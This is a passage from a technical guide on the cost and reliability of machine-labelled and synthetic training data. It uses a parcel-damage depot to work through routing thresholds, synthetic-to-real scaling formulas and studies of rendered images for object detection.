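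More data doesn't remove the effect of random labelling errors on a count. If 10% of parcels are damaged, the 80% accurate labeller marks 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, as damaged, and a million photographs would only make that wrong figure more precise. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the problem for a drug's side effects, with a true effect of 1.0. A labeller with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers with about 94% accuracy, whose errors depended on whether the patient had received the drug, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

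They also used eight language models to rescore pupils' essays from a real trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate.

Some systematic errors have known causes. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists a tendency for models to favour options that come earlier or are longer. Shuffling the options for each item makes the errors caused by their order closer to random. Other systematic errors come from the buyer's instructions. An example prompt in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) has the model score unclear cases at the lower end, which makes labels consistent but pushes every doubtful case the same way.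 The depot should compare machine and human labels separately for each type of damage, because overall accuracy can hide these errors.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

A buyer can split the labelling between a model and people. In this approach, called routing, the model labels everything and people relabel the items on which its confidence is low. The confidence threshold is hard to set because a model that reports 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time.

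*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelling among a fast model, a slower model that reasons at length, and a person. Each item gets an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Items below a first threshold keep the fast model's label, those between the first and second thresholds get the slower model's, and the rest go to a person. Both thresholds are set by experiment.

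To choose the thresholds, people first label a random calibration sample. A program then tries out many pairs of thresholds on this sample and counts the errors each pair would have let through, treating every item sent to a person as correct. Because a small sample can be lucky, the program adds a safety margin. If all m items in the sample have human labels and a share e of the final labels would be wrong, a pair passes when

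e + 1.645 · √(e(1 − e)/m) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest error rate the buyer will accept and 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. Among the pairs that pass, the program picks the cheapest.

For the depot, suppose ε is 5% and people label 400 photographs. Thresholds that let through 12 errors have an error rate of 3%, or 4.4% with the margin, so they pass. Thresholds that let through 16 errors fail, because their rate is 5.6% with the margin. With only 100 photographs, even 3 errors would be too many, because the smaller sample has a wider margin, which would raise the same 3% rate to 5.8%. A larger calibration sample therefore costs more at first but allows the depot to leave more of the labeling to the models.

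On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this method cut labelling costs by 78.51% with an average error rate of 4%. Across five datasets, the savings ranged from 46% to 86%. The slower model alone solved 96% of the MATH-500 problems, so people had to label few of them.

These savings depend on how the researchers priced the work. An answer key stood in for the person, and they priced each of its answers at 32,768 tokens of model output, the longest answer the models could give. Zeng and colleagues also left out the cost of labeling the 300 problems, out of 500, that they used for calibration. Including it would reduce the saving to about a third. In a project with 100,000 items, 300 labels would add little to the total cost.

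The method guarantees, with 95% probability over the choice of calibration sample, that the average error rate stays at or below ε. This guarantee assumes that the sample comes from the same source as the remaining items and that the human labels are correct. When the researchers calibrated on ordinary photographs and tested on artificially brightened ones, errors stayed below 5%, but savings fell from 41% to 21% as the brightening increased. The theory does not ensure that errors would stay this low under other changes.

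Limiting the average error can also be the wrong goal. Damage is rare, so a model that confidently labels every parcel intact would easily pass a 5% limit. The depot would need to calibrate on damaged parcels separately and limit the share of them that the system misses.

### A second model as critic

Routing by uncertainty depends on the labelling model being less confident when it is wrong. In *ACT as Human* (2025), Lin, Shi and colleagues instead give each item and its label to a critic, a model that estimates the probability that the label is wrong. People then review the items, starting with those the critic rates most likely to be mislabelled, until the budget runs out.

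The researchers tried this on six datasets of images, short texts and questions about medical scans. Classifiers trained only on machine labels scored 2.9 to 10.2 percentage points below those trained on human labels. When people reviewed between 10% and 34% of the items, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 3.3 points. But each review budget was equal to the labelling model's actual error rate, which a buyer would have to estimate from a human-labelled sample. The labelling model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer errors.

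How training uses the corrections can matter more than the critic. One standard method picks items for review at random, favoring suspicious ones, and weights each correction by one divided by the item's chance of being picked. A corrected item that had a 1% chance counts 100 times, because it stands in for similar items that nobody checked. On a dataset of car photographs with a small review budget, these large weights badly disrupted training, and accuracy was 11.5%. Reviewing every item above a suspicion threshold instead gave 86.0%, close to the 87.9% from human labels.

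In those training runs GPT-4o also criticised its own labels, although in separate tests a different model usually found errors more efficiently. Lin and colleagues recommend trying several models on a small human-labelled sample, then using the best one to label and the second-best to criticise. Yang and Wang found that leading models gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions in a standard test, so one can often catch another's errors. But in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), models labelling online replies agreed more with each other than with people. A critic that shares the labeller's bias will approve the biased labels, so people should also check a random sample of the items the critic approves.

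### Choosing what people label

Active learning is an older way to save on labels. People label a few examples, and a program trains a classifier on them. The program then looks for the unlabelled examples that would improve the classifier most, often those with the least certain predictions. People label these, the program retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats. Unlike routing, active learning leaves the remaining examples unlabelled.

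When a model charges a tenth of a cent per label, there is little reason to be selective about which examples it labels. Hakimi and colleagues started from 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. They tried four ways of choosing the comments, and none reliably beat picking them at random. Choosing the comments on which the classifier was least certain worked best overall. A ModernGBERT classifier trained on 530 human labels scored 0.703 with this method, against 0.677 with random choice. Those labels cost $44, while GPT-5.2 labelled the entire pool for $28 and the resulting classifier scored 0.771.

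The result might differ for an unfiltered pool. A language model had already removed the comments that weren't about immigration, and active learning is partly meant to find relevant examples. Active learning also remains attractive when only an expert can label the examples. If having two doctors label each X-ray costs $30, choosing well enough to need 500 X-rays instead of 1,000 saves $15,000. But the chosen examples are unusually difficult, so the buyer still needs a separate random sample to estimate error rates.

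### Where machine labels fail

Machine labels are least reliable when the task needs expert judgement that the model lacks. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and a DeepSeek model graded the same exam answers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts looked for clinically relevant errors, while the model's grades depended more on overlap in wording with the reference answer. Rare cases are even harder. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which open-source models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs. Reviewers without medical training wouldn't notice such mistakes, so the people at the end of the routing chain have to be experts.

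Contested categories are a different problem, because people don't agree on the right label either. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five professional annotators label each item in seven tasks, at about 8 cents a label. The annotators had detailed guidelines, revised after a pilot round, but agreement was still only 0.39 for deciding whether a text raised a privacy issue about disease, compared with 0.84 for sorting billing records into 31 types. On the TikTok comments, one crowdworker marked 37% as hostile in the main round and another marked 16%.

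A single machine label hides disagreement over borderline cases, which are all settled by the model's tendencies. Sometimes the category needs more work before anyone labels at scale. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of language that expresses approval or disapproval, found agreement too low to train a classifier on either human or machine labels. Paying a few people to label the same hundred items would be a cheap way to detect this problem.

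Models also do worse on things that appeared after their training data ends. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) asked models to define recently coined Korean words. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, correctly defined 57.5% of those coined before its training data ended and 19.5% of those coined later. When given one sentence using the word, it correctly defined 70.0% and 41.5%. A hate-speech labeller could miss a new slur for the same reason, and adding examples of its use to the instructions would help only partly. A new phenomenon also violates the assumption behind a routing guarantee, because the calibration sample contains no examples of it. If the depot's customers switch to padded paper envelopes, people should label a fresh random sample before anyone relies on the model's labels again.

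## How many real examples a synthetic set replaces

The break-even formula treats r, the number of real examples that one synthetic example replaces, as constant, but r tends to fall as the synthetic set grows. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) shows how fast r falls in a simple statistical model, then proposes a formula for ordinary training runs. "Surrogate" data includes both synthetic examples and real examples from a different source.

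### Estimating a hundred averages

Suppose the depot describes each photograph of a damaged parcel by d = 100 numbers, such as the brightness at 100 points, and wants to learn the average of each. The numbers are independent of one another, and each has a variance of 1 between photographs. The depot's error is the sum of the squared differences between its 100 estimates and the true averages. With n photographs, each estimate has an expected squared error of 1/n, so the total expected error is d/n. For 500 photographs, that is 0.2.

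Rendered images vary in the same way, but around slightly different averages, because the virtual cardboard doesn't quite match the real cardboard. Let G be the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of averages. An estimate from m renders alone has an error of G + d/m. Making more renders shrinks d/m but doesn't change G.

The depot can combine the two estimates, with weight α on the renders and 1 − α on the photographs. The expected error is then

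error = α²·(G + d/m) + (1 − α)²·d/n.

To find the best weight, write s for d/(G + d/m), so that the renders' own error is d/s. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = s/(n + s), and substituting this back gives

error = d/(n + s), where s = d/(G + d/m).

The renders therefore replace s photographs, and the mixture has an effective sample size of n + s. Rearranging the definition gives 1/s = 1/m + G/d, so s is always smaller than m and never exceeds d/G.

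With a gap of G = 0.1, the renders can replace at most 1,000 photographs. Divided among 100 averages, the gap is a squared error of 0.001 in each, the same as in an estimate from 1,000 photographs. A million renders would be enough to estimate the renderer's averages almost perfectly, but those averages are only as close to the truth as an estimate from 1,000 photographs.

The table shows how this works out at a cent per render.

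| Renders (m) | Cost | Photographs replaced (s) | Photographs replaced by one more render |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 | 91 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | $10 | 500 | 0.25 |
| 10,400 | $104 | 912 | 0.0077 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | 990 | 0.0001 |

A photograph costs the depot $1.30, the same amount *Human or Synthetic?* budgeted for a human-labelled sample ($13,000 for 10,000). If an error of 0.2 is good enough, the depot can take 500 photographs for $650 or make 1,000 renders for $10. An error of 0.02 requires an effective sample of 5,000, and renders can supply at most 1,000 of that. The depot would therefore need at least 4,000 photographs, however cheap rendering became.

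### When to stop rendering

Suppose the target requires an effective sample of N. The depot pays for N − s photographs and m renders, so its bill is

c_real·(N − s) + c_syn·m.

One more render replaces 1/(1 + mG/d)² of a photograph, and the depot should stop when this fraction falls to c_syn/c_real. Solving for m gives the stopping rule

m* = (d/G)·(√(c_real/c_syn) − 1).

At $1.30 per photograph and $0.01 per render, the square root of the price ratio is 11.4, so the depot should stop at about 10,400 renders, which replace about 912 photographs. It still needs 4,088 photographs, which cost $5,314. Adding $104 for the renders brings the total to about $5,420, compared with $6,500 for photographs alone. Continuing to 100,000 renders would cost another $896 and replace only 78 more photographs, which would have cost $101.

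The rule does not depend on N, so a depot with a stricter target should buy more photographs but the same number of renders. The exception is a target loose enough to meet with fewer than m* renders and no photographs, as with the error of 0.2.

Putting m* back into the bill gives the largest possible saving, before any fixed cost:

saving = (d/G)·(√c_real − √c_syn)².

For the depot this is $1,082, so a $5,000 pipeline would not pay for itself. By the same formula, halving the price of a render raises the saving by only $62, while halving the gap doubles it. A buyer who already has a cheap renderer should therefore work next on making the rendered cardboard more accurate.

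### Mixing without weights

Many projects put real and synthetic examples into one training set and count them all equally. In the same model, the error is then

error = (m/(n + m))²·G + d/(n + m).

With 4,088 photographs and 10,400 renders, this comes to about 0.058, nearly three times the 0.02 that the depot paid for. The photographs alone would have given 0.024, so adding the renders made the result worse. The renders make up 72% of the pool, but their best weight is only 18%. To apply that weight when training a neural network, the depot would multiply each render's contribution to the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by about 0.09.

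The depot can find the best weight by trying several and comparing the results on real photographs set aside for testing. With that weight, even poor synthetic data lowers the error slightly, because s is never zero. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a statistical result showing that pulling estimates of three or more averages slightly towards any fixed point can reduce their total error. The benefit may be negligible, though, since an unlimited supply of renders would replace only one photograph if G were 100.

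Without weights, adding renders to a fixed set of photographs can reduce the error at first and then increase it. The error is lowest when renders make up d/(2nG) of the pool, and it is higher than with photographs alone once their share passes d/(nG). With 4,088 photographs, the depot would do best to add about 570 renders, and adding more than about 1,320 would be worse than adding none. If it had fewer than 500 photographs, each further render would reduce the error.

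In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026) observed this U-shaped curve on brain scans. They trained a model to outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using 100 real scans cut into about 4,500 slices, and added between a quarter and eight times as much synthetic data. Moderate amounts lowered the error on real scans, and large amounts raised it again. They then deliberately degraded the synthetic scans by stopping the image generator before it had removed all the noise. This made the U sharper and lowered the best share of synthetic data.

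These experiments are consistent with the weighted model, because Shidani and colleagues tied the influence of the synthetic data to its quantity. Their generator had also learned from the same research company's other scans, which were part of a collection of more than 200,000 from two research companies. Part of the benefit therefore came from real data outside the training set, and a hospital with only 100 scans could not have trained the generator.

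A suggested rule of thumb is one to two synthetic examples per real one. This could be bad advice for the depot, where unweighted mixing of 4,088 photographs with twice as many renders would give an error of 0.053, more than double that of the photographs alone. But in *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026), the best mixture had seven synthetic images per real one, and mixtures did worse than real images alone only above about 22 to one. The best ratio depends on the gap and on how many real examples the buyer already has, so a ratio from another project is of little use.

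Shidani and colleagues also derive a formula for the best ratio, but its result depends on how the data is scaled. It gave 1.96 synthetic slices per real one when they measured variance on the original pixel scale, close to the observed optimum of 2. It gave 0.12 after they rescaled the pixels to unit variance, as many projects routinely do. Testing eight mixtures directly took them about 222 hours on a graphics processor.

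### A formula for ordinary training runs

A detector does more than estimate averages, and nobody can look up its d or G. Jain and colleagues therefore replace them with errors that a buyer can measure. Let E_real(n) be the excess error after training on n real examples alone, meaning the error above the lowest level that any amount of real data could reach. Let E_syn(m) be the excess error on real test data after training on m synthetic examples alone, and E_syn(∞) the floor it approaches as m grows. For a mixture with weight α on the synthetic part, they propose

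excess error ≈ α²·E_syn(∞) + [α²·(E_syn(m) − E_syn(∞))^(1/β) + (1 − α)²·E_real(n)^(1/β)]^β.

The exponent β determines how fast E_real(n) falls as real data is added. E_real(n) is proportional to n^(−β), so halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. If β = 1, E_real(n) = d/n, and E_syn(m) = G + d/m, then the formula reduces to the one for the hundred averages.

They derive formulas of this form for several statistical models, and tested it on three kinds of real data.

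| Task | Target data | Surrogate data | Fitted β | Real data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | IMDB film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 0.27 | 13 times as much |
| What is in the picture? | CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-100, photographs from other classes | 0.40 | 5.6 times as much |
| How soon does a cancer progress? | Gene activity of female patients | Gene activity of male patients | 1.55 | 1.6 times as much |

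The CIFAR-100 pictures had the wrong labels for the task, so the researchers replaced them with labels predicted by a model trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each task, they trained models on many combinations of n, m and α, averaged ten runs of each, and compared the errors with the formula's predictions, which matched well for most combinations. On the film reviews, training on the weighted mixture beat training on either source alone, while adding surrogate reviews to the unweighted mixture could make the results worse.

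However, none of these three tests used generated examples. The film reviews from another website, for instance, were real text. The predictions also started from the measured errors of the real-only and surrogate-only models at the same n and m. The tests therefore support the way the formula combines two known errors, but are weaker evidence that someone can forecast the result of a purchase ten times larger. The formula also assumes that both sources have the same β. The fitted exponents often differed somewhat, and the researchers then used the one from the real data.

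### Running a pilot

The formula suggests a procedure that a buyer can follow before placing a large order:

1. Train on real examples alone at several sizes, measure the error on real test data, and fit a curve of the form A + B·n^(−β).
2. Do the same with synthetic examples alone, still testing on real data. The constant in this curve, minus A, is the floor E_syn(∞).
3. Put both curves into the formula, find the best α for each n and m, and choose the cheapest combination that meets the target.
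4. Buy the data, train with that weight, and check the result.

Suppose the depot's detector makes errors on 12%, 7% and 4.5% of test photographs after training on 100, 400 and 1,600 photographs. The curve 0.02 + n^(−0.5) fits these figures exactly, where n is the number of training photographs. After training on 400, 1,600 and 10,000 renders instead, the detector makes errors on 11%, 8.5% and 7% of test photographs, which fits 0.06 + m^(−0.5), where m is the number of renders. These figures are invented, and real ones would fit a curve less closely.

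Training on the 10,000 renders alone gives a 7% error, the same as training on 400 photographs. For a mixture of 1,600 photographs and the 10,000 renders, the formula gives a best weight of about 0.29 on the renders and an error of 4.1%. Reaching that error with photographs alone would take about 2,190, so the renders replace roughly 590 photographs. Those photographs would cost $767 at $1.30 each, while the renders cost $100.

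If the depot had 10,000 photographs, the same renders would replace about 1,190. The strict cap of d/G therefore depends on assuming β = 1. When β is smaller, each further real example improves the model less, so it takes more of them to match a given improvement from synthetic data. The proportion of the real set replaced still falls, here from 37% to 12%. Those 1,190 photographs also correspond to an improvement of only about 0.05 percentage points, which a small error in either curve could cancel.

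Pilot results are noisy, especially with few synthetic examples. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), accuracy after training on a small synthetic set varied a lot between sets, because some happened to contain few examples that resembled the real data. The depot should repeat each small run with a fresh batch of renders and average the results. Mahmood and colleagues also account for uncertainty in the fitted curve, by choosing the purchase that minimises expected cost over the range of plausible curves.

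For a large model, the pilot can be expensive. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses each training run by how much it should improve the forecast at the intended size. Its forecasts were often close in accuracy to those fitted to all the available runs, while using about 10% of the total budget for those runs. The final training run also costs money, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how to choose the amount of data, model size and training length together when each example has a price. Data the buyer already owns reduces the bill but doesn't change the best total amount, unless the buyer already owns more than that.

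### Training on synthetic data first

Many projects train on synthetic data first and then continue on real data, a step called fine-tuning. An early formula for this arrangement came from Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*. For a fixed amount of real data, they found that the error after fine-tuning follows

error ≈ D·m^(−a) + C,

where m is the number of rendered images in the first stage. They called C the transfer gap. If C is above the error the buyer can accept, more images from the same renderer will never be enough, and the buyer has to change the renderer or the model. If C is low but a is small, the target is reachable in principle but may take an impractical number of images.

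In their experiments, the transfer gap was smaller for larger models and for models trained on scenes with several objects, varied lighting and varied backgrounds. Adding surface textures to the objects made the gap larger, possibly because the models learned to recognise objects by texture and neglected shape.

Mikami and colleagues also proposed a formula in which the amount of real data, n, varies too:

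error ≈ δ·(γ + m^(−a))·n^(−b).

Here the synthetic stage multiplies the error by the same factor, whatever the size of the real set. This has the same effect as multiplying the number of real examples, whereas in the hundred-averages model the renders add a fixed number. The difference matters a lot for a large real set, since a 20% increase adds the equivalent of 200 photographs for a depot with 1,000 and 20,000 for one with 100,000. The multiplier probably does not hold for a set that large. The same paper cites studies in which the benefit of pre-training vanished once there was enough real data.

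Materials science offers a measured exchange rate. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, trained a network to predict the density of polymers, first on simulated values and then on laboratory measurements. They varied both amounts and fitted

error = (0.0192 + 0.338·m^(−0.265))·n^(−0.239) + 0.0535,

with m simulated and n measured polymers. The ratio of the two slopes of this formula gives the number of further simulations that would reduce the error as much as one further measurement. At 71,068 simulations and 601 measurements, it was 221. A laboratory at that point should run more simulations only if each costs less than 1/221 of a measurement.

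The same formula implies that far fewer simulations were needed to match a measurement when the simulated set was small. With 601 measurements and 1,000 simulations, about two more simulations would have matched one more measurement, rising to about 25 with 10,000 simulations. Someone who planned the whole database around an early estimate of this rate would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

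The quality of the simulation also mattered. Errors for density kept falling across the full range of simulation counts, but errors for thermal conductivity levelled off after about 10,000 simulations. The thermal conductivity simulations were slightly biased, and their results varied a lot with the random starting positions of the molecules. In a larger follow-up, *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (2025), models trained on simulations and then on measurements did better than models trained on measurements alone for all 13 properties that had both kinds of data.

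A theoretical result supports keeping the two stages separate. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, compared mixed and two-stage training for a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The real and synthetic examples had the same kinds of input but different labelling rules, as when a biased model labels real photographs. If a fixed share p of a mixed training set is synthetic, the error never falls below a floor of order p² times the squared gap between the two rules, however much data the buyer adds. This floor matches the first term of the unweighted formula for the hundred averages.

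Synthetic data used only in the first stage affects only the starting point of the second. Enough real data can correct that starting point, so the floor disappears. A bad starting point can still do harm when real data is scarce, and the proof covers only this simple type of model. For the depot, two-stage training is a cheap alternative to include in the pilot because it uses the same photographs and renders.

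### What the simple model leaves out

A single gap G describes all the renders, but a renderer may be good at crushed corners and bad at water stains. If G is 0.05 for crushed parcels and 10 for wet ones, an unlimited number of renders would replace 2,000 photographs of crushed parcels but only 10 of wet ones. If most test photographs show crushed parcels, the depot will choose a weight that suits them and gives the wet renders far too much influence. On CIFAR-10, Shidani and colleagues found that their generator reproduced some classes more faithfully than others, and the benefit to the classifier differed accordingly. Fitting a separate pilot curve for each type of damage would reveal the problem, although rare types may have too few photographs to fit one.

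A generator may also leave some cases out entirely. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a generator that reproduces common facts in the right proportions but never produces rare ones. As a mixed training set grows, the model improves quickly, levels off once it has learned the common facts, and improves again only when the real part contains enough rare ones. If a tenth of the set is real, the second improvement begins at about ten times the set size at which the first ended. A buyer whose pilot stops on the plateau could conclude that more data is useless, when more real data would have helped.

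The simple model also treats every example as independent, but successive pictures from a belt camera may show the same parcel, and a thousand renders may share one 3D carton. For examples that come in a sequence, *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) divides their number by one plus twice the sum of the correlations between examples one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If neighbouring examples have a correlation of 0.9, and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.9, the divisor is 19. Ten thousand renders correlated in this way count as about 530 independent ones. In the hundred-averages model they would replace about 345 photographs, compared with 909 for 10,000 independent renders.

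*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which language models attempted tasks with software tools and were trained by rewarding success. The experiments varied the number of environments (the sets of tools and rules the model works with), tasks, and attempts at each task. For one model on mathematics and coding, doubling the environments cut the part of the loss that depended on them by about 25%. The corresponding figures were 16% for tasks and 7% for repeated attempts at the same tasks. The paper also estimates how much synthetic data of each kind can be added before performance collapses: about 9.4 synthetic environments for each real environment, 3.4 synthetic tasks for each real task, and 1.4 synthetic attempts for each real attempt.

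The simple model learns everything from the depot's own data, but most detectors now start from a model already trained on a huge collection of pictures. If that earlier training helped as much as 3,000 photographs, the depot would need an effective sample of only 2,000 more to reach an error of 0.02. The renders could still replace 912 of those if their errors were unrelated to the starting model's. But an image generator trained on the same web pictures may make some of the same errors, in which case its images would replace fewer. The depot should run its pilot on the starting model it plans to use, because a pilot on an untrained network could overstate the renders' value.

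## Rendered and generated images

The way a render is made determines how many photographs it can replace. To render parcels, an engineer has to decide what the cartons look like, how they lie on the belt, where the light comes from and how much all of this varies between pictures. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) tested such decisions one at a time for small factory parts, using a rendering program they released as open source.

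### The steps of a rendering pipeline

A pipeline starts with 3D assets, the digital models of the objects. Manufacturers often have exact ones because they designed their products on a computer. For other objects, someone can model the shape by hand or reconstruct it from photographs. One reconstruction method, Gaussian splatting, uses photographs from many sides to represent the object as a cloud of small coloured blobs, which software then converts into a solid surface. Generative models can produce a 3D object from a single photograph, but they have to invent the side the photograph doesn't show.

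Next, the program lays out a scene. It tries up to 1,000 random positions for each part and accepts one if most of the part is in view and the part doesn't overlap anything else. A physics simulation then lets the parts fall and come to rest. The program also adds distractors, objects the detector should learn to ignore.

The virtual camera sits at a random point around the scene and points towards its centre. Light comes from a panoramic photograph of some surroundings and from three lamps. Choosing the lamps' brightness uniformly at random would make too many pictures overexposed, so the program sets the total brightness for picture f, counting from 0 to N − 1, to

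E(f) = E_max · (f / (N − 1))^γ.

If γ is 2, for example, half the pictures get less than a quarter of the maximum brightness.

Domain randomisation means varying the appearance of a scene at random, beyond what is realistic. The program can colour the lamps and give each part a random material. If a steel screw has a different surface in every picture, the detector has to recognise it by its shape, and a real screw's surface is then just one more variation. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija, 2025) used more extreme textures, such as animal fur and artificial grass, in its renders of warehouse pallets.

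The program uses the scene description to export each object's class, outline, distance from the camera and orientation. Somebody still has to filter these labels, because even an almost completely hidden pallet has an exact label, and a detector could hardly learn to find it. Bay and colleagues left out pallets that were less than 25% visible, applied the same rule to their photographs, and then checked the images by hand for errors and duplicates.

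### Factory parts learned from renders alone

Araya-Martinez and colleagues rendered 32 kinds of screws, washers, sealing rings and air-hose fittings, some of which differ only in size. They used 4,000 renders to train and validate detectors, with 800 set aside for validation, and tested the detectors on 508 photographs with 19,672 labelled parts.

A detector draws a box around each object it finds. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size score 0.5 if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. mAP@50 counts a box as correct if it scores at least 0.5. It averages precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) over different levels of recall (the share of objects found), then averages over the classes to give a score out of 100.

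The best detector trained only on renders averaged a score of 95.1 over six runs. Removing the physics simulation lowered the score more than removing any other feature, apparently because parts resting on a common surface give the detector consistent clues about size. The source of the 3D assets also affected the score.

| Shape of the part | Surface of the part | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Design file or hand-made model | Random materials | 95.1 |
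| Design file or hand-made model | Realistic, made by hand | 92.5 |
| Design file or hand-made model | Generated from one photograph | 85.9 |
| Gaussian splatting | Random materials | 92.8 |
| Gaussian splatting | Taken from the photographs | 86.6 |
| Generated from photographs | Generated with the shape | 86.8 |

Random materials beat realistic ones on both kinds of shape tested. The surfaces from Gaussian splatting included shadows and highlights from the original photos, so these appeared in every render regardless of its lighting. A buyer without design files could therefore photograph each part from all sides, keep the reconstructed shape and discard the surface. This method did as well as modelling everything by hand.

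Random materials helped the detector with shiny steel balls, whose simulated reflections don't match real ones, but made it confuse rubber rings with washers more often.

Beyond a few thousand renders, adding more hardly helped. The last increase raised the score from 94.9 to 95.1, while adding one real photograph raised it to 97.1 and adding ten raised it to 98.8. A photograph in this collection can contain 64 labelled parts, so labelling ten may take several hours. The researchers didn't report results for a detector trained on the ten photographs alone. They also compared rendering settings on the same 508 photographs they used for the final score, so 95.1 may be slightly too high.

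### Landmines seen from a drone

Renders alone did much worse in *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues, 2026). The real images show inert mines on the ground, photographed from 5 to 20 metres up by a drone with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The dataset blends the two cameras' images in eleven proportions, from fully visible-light to fully thermal.

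The researchers rendered scenes with 21 types of mine and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make the renders resemble the drone's pictures. They applied the GAN to both the renders and the real images, which gave them three kinds of synthetic image, including the plain renders. They built fifteen training sets of 10,756 images each, with different shares of real and synthetic data, and a sixteenth set of about 43,000 that combined all the real and synthetic images. They trained two detectors, YOLOv11 and RF-DETR, on each set and tested all 32 models on the same 1,320 real images. The table shows mAP@50 for the models trained on the plain renders and on the combined set.

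| Training set | RF-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 73.1 | 71.4 |
| 30% renders | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| 50% renders | 71.4 | 69–70 |
| 70% renders | 69.8 | 64.2 |
| Renders only | 36.5 | 23.0 |
| All real and synthetic images | 69.8 | 76.3 |

Replacing half of the real images with renders, or with restyled real images, lowered scores by only 1.7 to 2.6 points. At a 70% share of renders, the drop grew to 3.3 points for RF-DETR and 7.2 for YOLOv11, and at higher shares both detectors' scores collapsed. Each score comes from one training run, and RF-DETR did slightly worse with 30% renders than with 50%, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

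This study doesn't show that renders can do half the work of a photographer. Like the pipetting study, it has no run on the remaining real images alone, and its real set was highly repetitive. Outside the test set there were 10,758 real images, apparently 978 scenes blended in eleven proportions each. If someone draws half of these images at random, the chance of missing all eleven versions of a given scene is 0.5¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. With only 30% of the images, the chance is 0.7¹¹, or about 2%. The set with 70% renders therefore still contained nearly every real scene, so the drone would have had to make almost all the same flights.

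Pooling all the data raised YOLOv11's score by 4.9 points and lowered RF-DETR's by 3.3. Part of YOLOv11's gain may be due to longer training, because both detectors were allowed up to 50 passes through their data and the pooled set was four times as large. A buyer can't assume that a dataset that helped one detector will help another.

The renders were weakest in thermal images. Replacing half of the real data with renders raised RF-DETR's score on purely visible images by 1.0 point but lowered it on purely thermal images by 4.1 points. The thermal simulation treated every mine as painted metal, bare metal or plastic and left out sensor noise, although a detector has to pick up the temperature contrast between mine and soil. The rendered thermal images were still useful as an addition. YOLOv11 gained 11.8 points on purely thermal images when it was trained on the pooled set.

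Training on renders alone reduced detection scores proportionally more for small objects. Averaged over both detectors, the score fell from 92.8 to 50.6 for anti-tank mines and from 48.3 to 6.9 for the much smaller anti-personnel mines. One likely reason is that the synthetic images measured 256 by 256 pixels and the real ones 640 by 512, so the smallest mines lost much of their detail. Rendering at the camera's full resolution is an easy fix and may help more than making the scenes look better.

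### Fruit and pallets

*Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (Hutter-Mironovova, 2026) trained detectors on photographs, on renders, or on renders and then photographs. The real training sets had only 50 or 100 photographs, showing seven kinds of plastic fruit on a table. The renders came from Isaac Sim, a robotics simulator, with random lighting, positions and overlaps. One test set had 100 photographs of plastic fruit against the same background as the training photographs, and another had 100 photographs of real fruit against a new background.

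| Training images | Plastic fruit, same background | Real fruit, new background |
|---|---|---|
| 50 photographs | 97.8 | 74.8 |
| 100 photographs | 98.3 | 70.3 |
| 1,000 renders | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| 5,000 renders | 65.6 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 renders, then 50 photographs | 97.4 | 74.7 |
| 5,000 renders, then 50 photographs | 97.5 | 73.7 |
| 1,000 renders, then 100 photographs | 98.3 | 74.3 |
| 5,000 renders, then 100 photographs | 98.4 | 68.0 |

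Hutter-Mironovova concludes that combining the two sources reduces the need for labelled photographs. These figures don't support that, because 50 photographs did as well without the renders. Adding 1,000 renders to 100 photographs raised the score on real fruit by four points, but adding 5,000 lowered it by two, and the runs weren't repeated, so it's unclear how much of this is chance. With the 50 photographs alone, switching to a newer detector, YOLO26s, raised the score on real fruit from 74.8 to 80.4, which was higher than any combination with renders.

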